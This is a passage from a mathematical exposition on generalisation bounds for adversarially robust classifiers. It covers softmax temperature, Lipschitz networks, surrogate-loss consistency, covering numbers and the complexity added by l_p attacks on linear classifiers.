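The condition no longer depends on the offset. It holds when the correct class has more than half of the softmax probability at temperature T. If all rivals trail by the same margin, that margin must exceed T log(K − 1), or about 2.2T for ten classes. A ten-class network whose logits all lie between −5 and 5 cannot meet the condition on any example once T exceeds 10/log 9 ≈ 4.55.

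The table uses m = 1 and the confident example from the previous section, where the correct class scores 5.0, one rival scores 1.5 and the other eight score −0.3 each.

| T | Raw constant, 2/T | Effective constant | Loss divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.88 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.25 |

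If every training example looks like this one under attack, and the complexity term is 0.1 times the effective constant, then the bound on the robust error, leaving out the confidence term, is 0.200 at T = 0.1, 0.192 at T = 0.5, 0.285 at T = 1 and 0.92 at T = 2. Tuning the temperature lowers the bound by less than one percentage point compared with T = 0.1, where the loss is close to the ramp loss. The offset matters much more, as the bound is 0.08 with m = 3.5 and T = 0.1.

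Raising T never lowers the capped loss divided by c, so the direction of the trade is always the same. When m = 0, c stays at log 2. On a correctly classified example all the differences $z_j-z_y$ are negative, so a larger T brings them closer to zero and raises the loss. A longer calculation gives the same result for positive m.

A high temperature can produce a bad classifier as well as a bad bound. With two classes and a large T, the loss is almost linear in the margin, so minimising it amounts to maximising the average margin. That average can be high even if many inputs are misclassified. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for 1-Lipschitz functions, there are pairs of non-overlapping classes on which every maximiser of the average margin has an error rate arbitrarily close to 1/2. Such a classifier may still have a very small generalisation gap.

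### Temperature and the scale of the logits

Rescaling the last layer can cancel any change in temperature. Suppose a network's layer norms multiply to 1,000. Making its last layer ten times larger raises the product to 10,000, but the losses stay the same if T and m also rise from 1 to 10. Any bound proportional to the product of the norms must be the same for both networks, so it depends on the weights and the temperature only through their ratio.

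Training with cross-entropy tends to make the weights grow in this way. Béthune and colleagues show that an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant must go to infinity as its cross-entropy on the training set goes to zero. In their MNIST experiment, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold in 25 epochs while accuracy stayed near 99%.

Rescaling a finished network also leaves its true robustness unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified $\ell_2$ radius as the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides both the margin and $L$ by $T$, so the radius stays the same.

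Setting T before training, unlike rescaling a finished network, changes which network the training finds. Chiron and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, looking for the scale at which the network's confidence best matched its accuracy. For a finished 1-Lipschitz network, multiplying the logits by about 1.85 gave the best match. When they trained separate networks with different Lipschitz limits, the best limit was about 32. They attribute most of this difference to the 1-Lipschitz network's much lower accuracy.

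### Choosing the temperature after seeing the data

The generalisation theorem holds for a loss fixed before seeing the data. Someone who tries several temperatures and keeps the one with the best bound has used the data to choose the loss, so the stated probability no longer applies.

The usual repair is a union bound. To choose among N temperatures, we prove the theorem for each of them with failure probability δ/N. The chance that any of the N statements fails is then at most δ, so the bound holds for whichever temperature we pick. For a loss between 0 and 1, the confidence term becomes

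$$3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.018 for one temperature, 0.023 for eight and 0.031 for a thousand.

We can also allow every temperature up to some limit T₀. We use the grid T₀/2, T₀/4, T₀/8 and so on, and give the k-th value the failure probability $\delta/2^k$, so that the probabilities add up to δ. After choosing any T, we round it down to the nearest grid value. This cannot raise the capped training term, which never decreases with T, and it at most doubles the effective constant. When m = 0, only the ratio of weights to temperature matters, so a bound that holds at T = 1 for all norm limits at once already covers every temperature.

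So choosing T afterwards weakens the guarantee only slightly, but a proof has to account for that choice. The same applies to the width γ of a ramp loss.

### Experiments with Lipschitz-constrained networks

In an ordinary network the weights can cancel the effect of temperature, so the cleanest experiments fix the Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues trained the same 1-Lipschitz convolutional network on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10, without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1/8 to 4. At high temperatures, training and validation accuracy stayed close together but soon stopped improving. At low temperatures, the network needed more data to close the gap between the two. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 training images raised validation accuracy from 37.8% to 62.8% at T = 1/8, but only from 33.8% to 40.6% at T = 4.

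This is the pattern the bound suggests, although the gap here is in ordinary accuracy, without an attacker. On the full dataset, however, the same networks' robust accuracy under a PGD attack of $\ell_2$ radius 36/255 rose from 52.5% at T = 1/8 to a peak of 56.8% at T = 1/4, then fell to 39.5% at T = 4.

Chiron and colleagues absorb the temperature into the network's Lipschitz constant, so limiting that constant to L corresponds to setting T = 1/L in a 1-Lipschitz network. They trained networks based on ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different fixed limits. The table gives test accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack (a standard ensemble of attacks) with $\ell_2$ radius 0.5, and with a certificate of radius 36/255 (about 0.14).

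| Lipschitz limit L | Equivalent T | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

An intermediate temperature, 1/4, again gave the best robust accuracy among the values shown. At L = 1 the network was too constrained to fit the data well. However, the table omits training accuracies, so it does not show how much of the error is training error and how much is the generalisation gap.

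The paper's method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), chooses the Lipschitz limit L automatically. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that best fits the network's probabilities to held-out data and divides L by that temperature, so overconfidence tightens the limit. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. The resulting network reached 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.8% at L = 4, so matching confidence to held-out data did not produce the most robust network. Adding an offset of 3 to the loss raised robust accuracy to 53.0% but lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

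LiST's final limits were lower with less training data: 34.7 for 50,000 images, 27.1 for 25,000, 15.7 for 10,000, 12.9 for 5,000 and 5.2 for 1,000. Chiron and colleagues attribute this to the task being simpler. Another possible explanation is that LiST keeps norm-based complexity bounds roughly constant. These bounds are proportional to L/√n, which was between 0.15 and 0.19 in all five cases, so L grew roughly as √n. Five settings are too few to tell whether this is a coincidence.

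Once L is fixed, returning the held-out images to the training set shrinks the upper bound on the generalisation gap, but the gap itself can still grow. Chiron and colleagues also use the L/√n rate to argue that returning the images cannot harm generalisation, which is too strong a conclusion. In their tests, doing so was mostly harmless, and clean accuracy rose by at most half a point.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, turn the generalisation theorem around. For a ramp loss of fixed width, they rearrange it into a lower limit on the training loss:

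$$\text{training ramp loss}\;\ge\;\text{error probability}-2\,\mathfrak R_S-\text{confidence term}.$$

They argue that a Lipschitz network has low complexity and so cannot achieve large margins on all its training data, and that the loss should therefore stop rewarding examples that already have a good margin. The inequality supports this only where the error probability is high. If a constrained network can classify nearly everything correctly, the right-hand side is close to zero or negative and does not rule out a small training loss.

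The logit annealing loss is the soft margin loss multiplied by T and by $(1-p)^\beta$, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class after applying the offset and temperature. The experiments use T = 0.75, β = 5 and usually an offset of 2. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with this loss in a small Lipschitz network raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. This comparison changes the offset, temperature and annealing factor together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Varying β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100 changed certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by only 0.24 points, so annealing strength seems to matter little within that range.

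The annealing factor also increases the effective constant in the bound. With an offset of 2 and T = 0.75, the constant is 0.98 without annealing and about 1.8 with β = 5, because the factor lowers the loss for an error and makes the loss function steeper. But it also makes confident examples add less to the training term.

### High training temperatures and gradient attacks

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report a much larger apparent benefit in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. They trained networks without adversarial examples at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then attacked them using the loss at T = 1. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 was zero at a training temperature of 1, 0.56% at 10, 91.1% at 30 and 94.3% at 100. Clean accuracy stayed near 95%.

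Robustness this high without adversarial training is suspicious, and the scale of the logits probably explains it. A network trained at T = 100 needs score differences in the hundreds to fit its data. If the correct class leads by 500, every other class has a softmax probability of at most $e^{-500}$ at T = 1, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the loss also vanishes, so PGD has no direction to move in. Dividing the logits by 100 before the attack would restore the gradient without changing any prediction. Attacking at T = 1 therefore weakens the gradients of a network trained at T = 100, although Xuan and colleagues hold that it avoids weakening them.

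Their other results support this. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network trained at T = 100 kept only 37.3% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is no higher than that. It is probably much lower, because at T = 1 the same attack left 19.2% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none.

Xuan and colleagues concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks, which push the input towards one chosen wrong class. They include two components of AutoAttack in this category. One of these maximises a ratio of differences between logits, which does not change when all logits are multiplied by the same factor. They do not report accuracy under either component, or under any attack that works without gradients. On this evidence, the gain comes from how the network interacts with one attack, and does not show that the robust error fell.

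They also tried temperature in adversarial training, where the problem is less severe. Their loss adds a term for clean images at temperature T to a term for attacked images at T = 1. Raising T from 1 to 70 increased accuracy under PGD from 42.6% to 49.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.7% to 84.3%. But the gradient of the clean term is at most proportional to 1/T, so at high temperature that term has almost no effect on training. The experiment may therefore mostly compare training on a mixture of clean and attacked images with training on attacked images alone.

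### Does minimising the surrogate minimise the robust error?

Dividing by c gives a valid upper bound on the robust error, but does not show that the network with the smallest surrogate loss is also the most robust. A surrogate is *consistent* for a class of classifiers if, on every data distribution, driving its risk to the lowest value in the class also drives the robust error to its lowest value. A related condition, *calibration*, requires this separately at each input. Calibration here does not mean that confidence matches accuracy. Without an attacker, many convex losses, including the logistic loss, are consistent over the class of all classifiers.

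Under attack, however, the worst-case version of a convex, non-increasing margin loss is not calibrated for broad classes of binary classifiers, including neural networks with one hidden layer, as Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) show in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*.

A single input whose two labels are equally likely shows why. Let φ be the loss as a function of the margin, and let a and b be the lowest and highest scores in the perturbation set. The expected worst-case loss is

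$$\tfrac12\varphi(a)+\tfrac12\varphi(-b)\;\ge\;\varphi\Big(\frac{a-b}{2}\Big)\;\ge\;\varphi(0).$$

The first inequality uses convexity, and the second holds because a ≤ b. A score of zero everywhere attains the minimum. But a zero score counts as an error for both labels, so the robust error is 1, whereas a classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 1/2. With two classes, the soft margin loss is convex and non-increasing for every m and T, so this problem remains at every temperature.

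The ramp loss avoids this problem because it is not convex. When the score is zero, the loss is 1 for either label. When the score is γ throughout the perturbation set, the loss is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, an average of 1/2. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the worst-case ramp loss is calibrated for networks with one hidden layer if their weights can be arbitrarily large.

Calibration does not guarantee consistency, though. Awasthi and colleagues also construct a distribution on a disc, with carefully chosen label noise, on which minimising any continuous margin loss gives the wrong linear classifier. The result extends to worst-case versions of non-increasing losses, including the ramp. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, explain that the problem cannot be solved by minimising the loss separately at each point. The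 perturbation sets of neighbouring inputs overlap, so a score that helps one input can hurt another. Awasthi and colleagues show that the ramp loss is consistent under extra conditions, for example that some classifier in the class attains the surrogate's minimum.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that for worst-case convex losses, and also for the worst-case sigmoid loss, no guarantee valid for all distributions can bound the gap between the robust error and the best in the class below 1/2, even when the surrogate risk is optimal. The sigmoid fails because its values at margins M and −M have the same sum for every M, so at an input with evenly split labels, a confident answer has the same expected loss as a score of zero. Useful guarantees are possible for both the hinge and the sigmoid loss if the labels are never close to evenly split.

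For the worst-case ramp loss and linear classifiers whose constant term is at most B in size, Zhong proves that

$$\text{excess robust error}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{\min(B,\gamma)}\,\big(\text{excess ramp loss}+\text{minimisability gap}\big).$$

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value in the class. The minimisability gap is the lowest ramp loss that one classifier can reach overall, minus the average of the lowest values reachable at each input separately. If γ is larger than B, the factor is γ/B. Multiplying it by the ramp's Lipschitz constant of 2/γ gives 2/B, which doesn't depend on γ. Widening the ramp beyond B therefore flattens the loss but doesn't improve this guarantee any further.

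The upper bounds still hold despite these negative results. If the worst-case surrogate loss is close to zero, so is the robust error, whether or not the surrogate is consistent. In the example with evenly split labels, cross-entropy divided by log 2 equals 1, so the bound is true but vacuous. Inconsistency matters when noisy labels, or overlap between the perturbation sets of different classes, prevent the robust error from being close to zero. In those cases, a network with a lower surrogate loss may be less robust than one with a higher loss.

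## How does a covering number bound the gap when there is no attacker?

Without an attacker, every network in the class is evaluated on the same n training inputs, so the counting argument applies directly. The bound is tighter when fewer weight settings are needed to approximate every network in the class.

### Covering the weights

For the single-weight classifier wx, with |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B, a grid of MB/ζ weights was enough. Halving ζ doubles the number of grid points, which adds only log 2 to the logarithm of that number.

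A network layer has a matrix of weights, with p entries and norm at most M, which we want to approximate to within η. We choose matrices from the ball of norm at most M one at a time, each more than η away from all earlier ones, until we can't add another. Every matrix in the ball is then within η of a chosen one, since otherwise we could add it.

To count them, draw a small ball of radius η/2 around each. The small balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius M + η/2, which is at most 3M/2 if η ≤ M. Volume in p dimensions grows as the p-th power of the radius, so there are at most $(3M/\eta)^p$ small balls, and

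$$\log N\le p\,\log\frac{3M}{\eta}.$$

*Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (Long and Sedghi, 2019) gives this proof for any norm. For a 100 × 100 matrix and η = M/100, the bound on log N is 10,000 × log 300, or about 57,000.

The general definition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lets the centres of a cover lie outside the set. The construction above keeps them inside, so the approximating matrices obey the same norm limits as the originals, which is useful below.

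### From the weights to the losses

A network with $l$ layers computes $f(x)=W_l\,\rho(W_{l-1}\cdots\rho(W_1x))$. The activation $\rho$ acts on each coordinate, maps 0 to 0 and never increases the distance between two points. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. We write $s_j$ for an upper limit on the spectral norm of $W_j$, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

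Now replace the layers one at a time with matrices from their covers, with precision $\eta_j$ in layer j. The vector that reaches layer j has length at most B times the product of the earlier norms. Replacing $W_j$ changes the layer's output by at most $\eta_j$ times that length, and the later layers can stretch this change by the product of their own norms. Adding up the changes from all layers gives

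$$\|f(x)-\hat f(x)\|_2\;\le\;B\sum_{j=1}^{l}\eta_j\prod_{k\ne j}s_k\;=\;BP\sum_{j=1}^{l}\frac{\eta_j}{s_j},\qquad P=\prod_{k=1}^{l}s_k .$$

This is where the product of layer norms comes from. If every layer has norm 2 and B = 1, an error of 0.01 in the first layer's weights can change the output of a three-layer network by 0.04 and the output of a ten-layer network by 5.12. The calculation assumes that each layer stretches the error as much as it can. Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) list this assumption as one source of looseness, because the proof doesn't account for how the layers interact.

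Xiao and colleagues use the Frobenius norm in place of the spectral norm. The proof is the same, but the product can be much larger. For example, a length-preserving square matrix of width h has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √h.

We can get all logits within ζ by giving each layer the same relative precision, $\eta_j/s_j=\zeta/(lBP)$. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add. The logits therefore have a cover with log N at most $p\log(3lBP/\zeta)$, where p is now the number of weights in the whole network.

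The last step uses the loss. If its $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is L, a ζ/L-cover of the logits is a ζ-cover of the losses:

$$\log N(\zeta)\;\le\;p\,\log\frac{3\,l\,L\,B\,P}{\zeta}.$$

L is √2/γ for the ramp loss and √2/T for the soft margin loss. Halving γ or T adds p log 2 to the right-hand side.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is a drawback, but ignoring the weights and covering all functions with a given Lipschitz constant would be worse. Telgarsky shows that the log size of a standard cover of this kind grows exponentially with the input dimension.

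### Dudley's integral

With a single precision ζ, the rounding error and Massart's lemma together give

$$\mathfrak R_S\;\le\;\zeta+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\zeta)}{n}}.$$

A small ζ makes the second term large, and a large ζ makes the first term large. Dudley's integral avoids having to pick one value. Its proof starts from one fixed pattern of losses and reaches any other pattern through a series of corrections, using covers whose precision halves at each step. The early corrections are large, but there are few to choose from. The later ones come from long lists, but each is small. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of each set of corrections by their size times the square root of the log of their number, so the long lists contribute little. For losses between 0 and 1, the sum over all steps is at most

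$$\mathfrak R_S\;\le\;\inf_{\alpha>0}\left[4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{1/2}\sqrt{\log N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta\right],$$

where ζ measures the root-mean-square difference between two patterns over the n examples. The term 4α pays for stopping the corrections at a finite precision.

Telgarsky cites a lower bound by Sudakov which shows that Dudley's integral matches the complexity up to logarithmic factors. So if the final bound is far too large, the main reasons must be in other steps, such as using a larger cover than necessary.

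For the weight cover, we can let α go to 0. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of log(1/ζ) between 0 and 1/2 is 1 + log 2. The integral is therefore at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{p\,(1+\log(6lLBP))}$, and

$$\mathfrak R_S\;\le\;6\sqrt{\frac{p\,\big(1+\log(6\,l\,L\,B\,P)\big)}{n}}.$$

The product of norms now appears only inside a logarithm, and so do the margin and the temperature. Long and Sedghi obtain the same kind of dependence from an inequality by Giné and Guillou. They point out that the standard way of using Dudley's integral gives an exponentially worse result. That standard way ignores the fact that the loss never exceeds 1 and integrates over the whole range that the network's outputs would allow, which is up to LBP from the loss of the zero network. The result is

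$$\mathfrak R_S\;\le\;6\,LBP\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1+\log 6l)}{n}}.$$

The theorem of Xiao and colleagues has this form, with 24 in place of 6 and log 3l in place of 1 + log 6l. The last step of their proof establishes the bound only with 48 in place of 24, but the calculation here gives a smaller bound than the one they state, so their theorem still holds. A complexity term proportional to 1/T or 1/γ, as in the discussion of temperature above, belongs to this second form. The second form is the better of the two when LBP is small.

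The bound still grows with √(p/n), which limits how much the logarithm helps. If 6lLBP is at least 1, the first bound falls below 1/2 only when p is less than n/144. With 50,000 training images, that means at most 347 weights.

### Covering the outputs instead of the weights

Many different weight matrices produce almost the same outputs on the training data, and a cover of the weights lists them separately. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) cover the products of weights and data instead. Their main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a weighted average of many terms with an unweighted average of a few.

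Suppose a vector U is a weighted average of N building blocks, none longer than r. Draw k blocks at random, choosing each with probability equal to its weight in the average. The mean of the k draws has expected value U. Since the draws are independent, its expected squared distance from U is at most r²/k. Some list of k blocks must do at least as well as this expectation, so its mean is within r/√k of U. There are at most $N^k$ such lists. Taking k = r²/ζ², rounded up, gives precision ζ, and the log of the cover's size is at most k log N.

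In a layer with d inputs and h units, each weight connects one input coordinate to one unit. The layer's output on the whole training set is a sum of dh pieces, one for each connection. We rescale the pieces to a common length and allow both signs, which makes N = 2dh building blocks. Let b be the sum, over the units, of the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, blocks of length r = bB are long enough for their coefficients to add up to at most 1. Any missing probability goes in equal parts to a block and its negative, which cancel. Hence

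$$\log N(\zeta)\;\le\;\Big\lceil\frac{b^2B^2}{\zeta^2}\Big\rceil\log(2dh).$$

The width and the input dimension affect only the number of blocks to choose from at each draw, so they appear inside the logarithm. The number of draws depends on the norms and the precision. For bB = 1 and ζ = 0.1, 100 draws are enough for a layer of any size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units then has a log covering number of at most 1,451, whereas the weight cover gives a bound of 3.4 million. But the number of draws grows as 1/ζ², so at ζ = 0.001 Maurey's lemma gives a bound of 14.5 million, compared with 8 million from the weight cover.

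For a deep network, Bartlett and colleagues cover the first layer's outputs, then treat each element of that cover as a fixed input to the second layer and cover the second layer's outputs, and so on. This requires the inputs to stay the same whatever the later weights are, which an attacker prevents. Errors grow through the later layers as before, by the product of their spectral norms. The smallest total cover gives layer i a share of the permitted error proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$. Leaving out the rounding of the number of draws, the losses then satisfy

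$$\log N(\zeta)\;\le\;\frac{L^2B^2P^2}{\zeta^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{l}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3}\log(2h^2),$$

where h is now the largest dimension of any layer, including the input. Halving γ or T quadruples this bound.

Dudley's integral is essential for a cover of this kind, because a single precision would give a complexity that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$. The integral gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ up to a factor of $\log n$, since $\sqrt{\log N}$ is proportional to $1/\zeta$, which integrates to a logarithm.

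The result is the spectrally normalised margin bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\left(\frac{BP}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{l}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma(f)$ is at most the fraction of training examples with margin γ or less, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms of n and h. The norms $s_i$ and $b_i$ can be those of the trained network, because a union bound covers all possible limits on them.

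As with temperature, only the ratio of P to γ matters. Nagarajan points out that a bound with γ alone would be invalid. Bartlett and colleagues also allow $b_i$ to measure the distance from $W_i$ to a reference matrix fixed in advance. For a ResNet, whose layers add a correction to their input, they suggest the identity matrix.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this the tightest bound on the Rademacher complexity of deep networks without an attacker. However, the bound can still depend on the width h through the ratio $b_i/s_i$, which lies between 1 and h when the reference matrix is zero. The ratio is small if a few units have most of the weight. For a square matrix that preserves all lengths, every unit's incoming weights have norm 1, so $b_i=h$ and $s_i=1$.

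The product of spectral norms is harder to avoid, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that the complexity of the network's outputs grows at least in proportion to it. Their lower bound does not include the other factor. It applies to the outputs before a bounded loss is applied, so it does not contradict the logarithm in the weight-cover bound.

Long and Sedghi compare the two approaches on a network with l layers, h units per layer and h classes. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and differs from the identity by a matrix of spectral norm 1. Up to constants, their parameter-counting bound is $h\,(l+\sqrt{l\log L})/\sqrt n$, and the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is $L\,2^l\,l^{3/2}\,h\log(hl)/\sqrt n$. Both grow at least in proportion to the width, but at ten layers the factor $2^l\,l^{3/2}$ in the Bartlett bound is about 32,000, while the term l in the parameter-counting bound is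 10.

### A two-layer example

A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 2 outputs has 1,002,000 weights. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, both spectral norms are at most 1 and both $b_i$ are at most 2. For a ramp loss with γ = 0.5, L is 2.83.

At a loss precision of 0.1, the weight cover gives

$$\log N\le 1{,}002{,}000\times\log\frac{3\times2\times2.83}{0.1}\approx 5.1\text{ million}.$$

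Maurey's lemma gives

$$\log N\le\frac{2.83^2}{0.1^2}\times\big(2\times2^{2/3}\big)^3\times\log(2{,}000{,}000)\approx 371{,}000,$$

which is 14 times smaller. The advantage depends on the small value of b. If the first layer instead preserves all lengths, $b_1$ is 1,000 and the second figure rises to 12 billion, while the first stays the same.

With 50,000 training examples, Massart's lemma gives a complexity below 1/2 only if log N is below 6,250, so neither cover is close to useful. The table shows how many training examples each method needs to bring its complexity bound down to a given value, with $b_1=b_2=2$ and the best choice of precision.

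| Method | Complexity of 0.2 | Complexity of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cover, single precision | 410 million | 230 billion |
| Weight cover, Dudley's integral | 4.1 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Maurey's lemma, single precision | 74 million | 12 trillion |
| Maurey's lemma, Dudley's integral | 320 million | 380 billion |

For a gap of 0.2, Maurey's lemma with a single precision needs the fewest examples, because the constant of 12 in Dudley's integral outweighs the benefit of combining many precisions. For a gap of 0.01, the integral cuts the number of examples Maurey's lemma needs by a factor of about 30, but the weight cover needs even fewer because its size grows so slowly as the precision becomes finer. Applying the integral to the weight cover saves only a logarithmic factor, which does not make up for the larger constant at either gap.

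Bartlett and colleagues also state their bound with explicit constants, which are larger than those behind the table. For a two-layer network of width 1,000 trained on 50,000 examples, with zero reference matrices, the complexity term is

$$\frac{72\,\log(2{,}000)\,\log(50{,}000)}{\sqrt{50{,}000}}\cdot\frac{BP}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The first fraction is 26.5, and the last factor is at least $2^{3/2}$ because every $b_i/s_i$ is at least 1. No margin can exceed √2BP, so a larger γ would make every training example count as an error. For any smaller γ, the term is at least 53. The explicit bound is therefore vacuous at this width and sample size, whatever the weights are.

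## What does an attacker add to the complexity of a linear classifier?

The covering arguments in the previous section do not apply directly under attack, because the worst perturbation of an input depends on the network. But for a linear classifier with two classes, we can solve the attacker's problem exactly and see what the attack adds to the complexity.

### The worst perturbation

The classifier has a weight vector w with d entries and predicts the sign of the score w·x. For a label y of +1 or −1, its margin is y w·x, and adding a perturbation δ to x changes the margin by y w·δ. The worst $\ell_\infty$ attack of size ε moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Moving coordinate j lowers the margin by ε|w_j|, so the whole attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁.

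Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, give the formula for any $\ell_p$ attack:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

By Hölder's inequality, no perturbation can reduce the margin by more than this amount, and some perturbation always reduces it by exactly this amount. Since the loss never increases as the margin grows, the worst-case loss is the loss at this reduced margin.

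For example, a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 1/28 has ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 28. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with ε = 0.1 lowers every margin by 2.8, compared with only 0.1 for an $\ell_2$ attack with the same ε.

### The extra complexity term

The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ in the margin, so the complexity of the worst-case losses is at most 1/γ times that of the worst-case margins. For a class of weight vectors $\mathcal W$, the complexity of the worst-case margins is

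$$\tilde{\mathfrak R}=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i y_i\,w\cdot x_i-\varepsilon\,\bar\sigma\,\|w\|_q\Big],\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i .$$

The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. The first part gives the complexity without an attacker. In the second part, if heads outnumber tails then $\bar\sigma$ is positive, and the best choice is w = 0, which contributes nothing. If tails outnumber heads, the best choice is the w with the largest dual norm in the class, which we call D, and it contributes $\varepsilon D|\bar\sigma|$. Each case is equally likely, and the average of $|\bar\sigma|$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$. The attacker therefore adds at most

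$$\frac{\varepsilon D}{2\sqrt n}.$$

Now suppose ‖w‖₂ is at most W and the attack is in $\ell_\infty$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖w‖₁ is at most √d‖w‖₂, with equality when all weights have the same size. So D = W√d, and the extra term is at most $\varepsilon W\sqrt d/(2\sqrt n)$.

### An example the size of MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. For ε = 0.1, the extra term is

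$$\frac{0.1\times28\,W}{2\sqrt{60{,}000}}\approx0.0057\,W.$$

Without an attacker, the complexity is at most $WB/\sqrt n$ if no image is longer than $B$. An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has length at most 28, which gives a bound of $0.114W$, twenty times the attack term. If the images have length 10, the bound is $0.041W$, still seven times the attack term.

The √d is easier to understand if we measure the attack in $\ell_2$. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The attack term is half this distance times $W/\sqrt n$, so it exceeds the clean term's bound only if the largest perturbation is more than twice as long as the longest image.

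The attacker does more harm indirectly, by shrinking the training margins. Suppose every training image has a clean margin of at least 3 under the equal-weight classifier above, and the attack reduces this to 0.2. To keep the training ramp loss at zero, we have to reduce γ from 3 to 0.2, which raises the clean term from 0.038 to 0.57. The attack term adds only 0.03. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − M), Khim and Loh show that the attack raises the average training loss by at most ε‖w‖_q times the fraction of examples whose worst-case margin is below 1.

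### Which norm should limit the weights?

The factor √d comes from limiting the weights in one norm while the attack depends on another. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, work out the general case. If the weights have $\ell_r$ norm at most W, then

$$D=W\max\big(1,\;d^{\,1/q-1/r}\big).$$

The attack term does not depend on the dimension when r is at most q. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, q = 1, so removing the dimension requires an $\ell_1$ bound on the weights. For an $\ell_2$ attack, an $\ell_2$ bound is enough. When the attack, data and weights are all measured in $\ell_2$, the attack term is $\varepsilon W/(2\sqrt n)$ and the clean term is at most $BW/\sqrt n$, whatever the dimension.

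This seems to favour an $\ell_1$ limit against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but W limits a different norm in each case. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, point out that the best norm also depends on how many weights a good classifier needs and how many input coordinates are non-zero. The table compares the two limits for MNIST-sized data with pixel values between 0 and 1. The good classifier has equal-sized weights and $\ell_2$ norm 1, and each W is just large enough to allow it. For the $\ell_1$ limit, the clean term is at most $W\sqrt{2\log(2d)/n}$.

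| Non-zero weights in the good classifier | Limit on the class | Clean term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | $\ell_2$ norm ≤ 1 | 0.114 | 0.0057 |
| 784 | $\ell_1$ norm ≤ 28 | 0.438 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | $\ell_2$ norm ≤ 1 | 0.114 | 0.0057 |
| 4 | $\ell_1$ norm ≤ 2 | 0.031 | 0.0004 |

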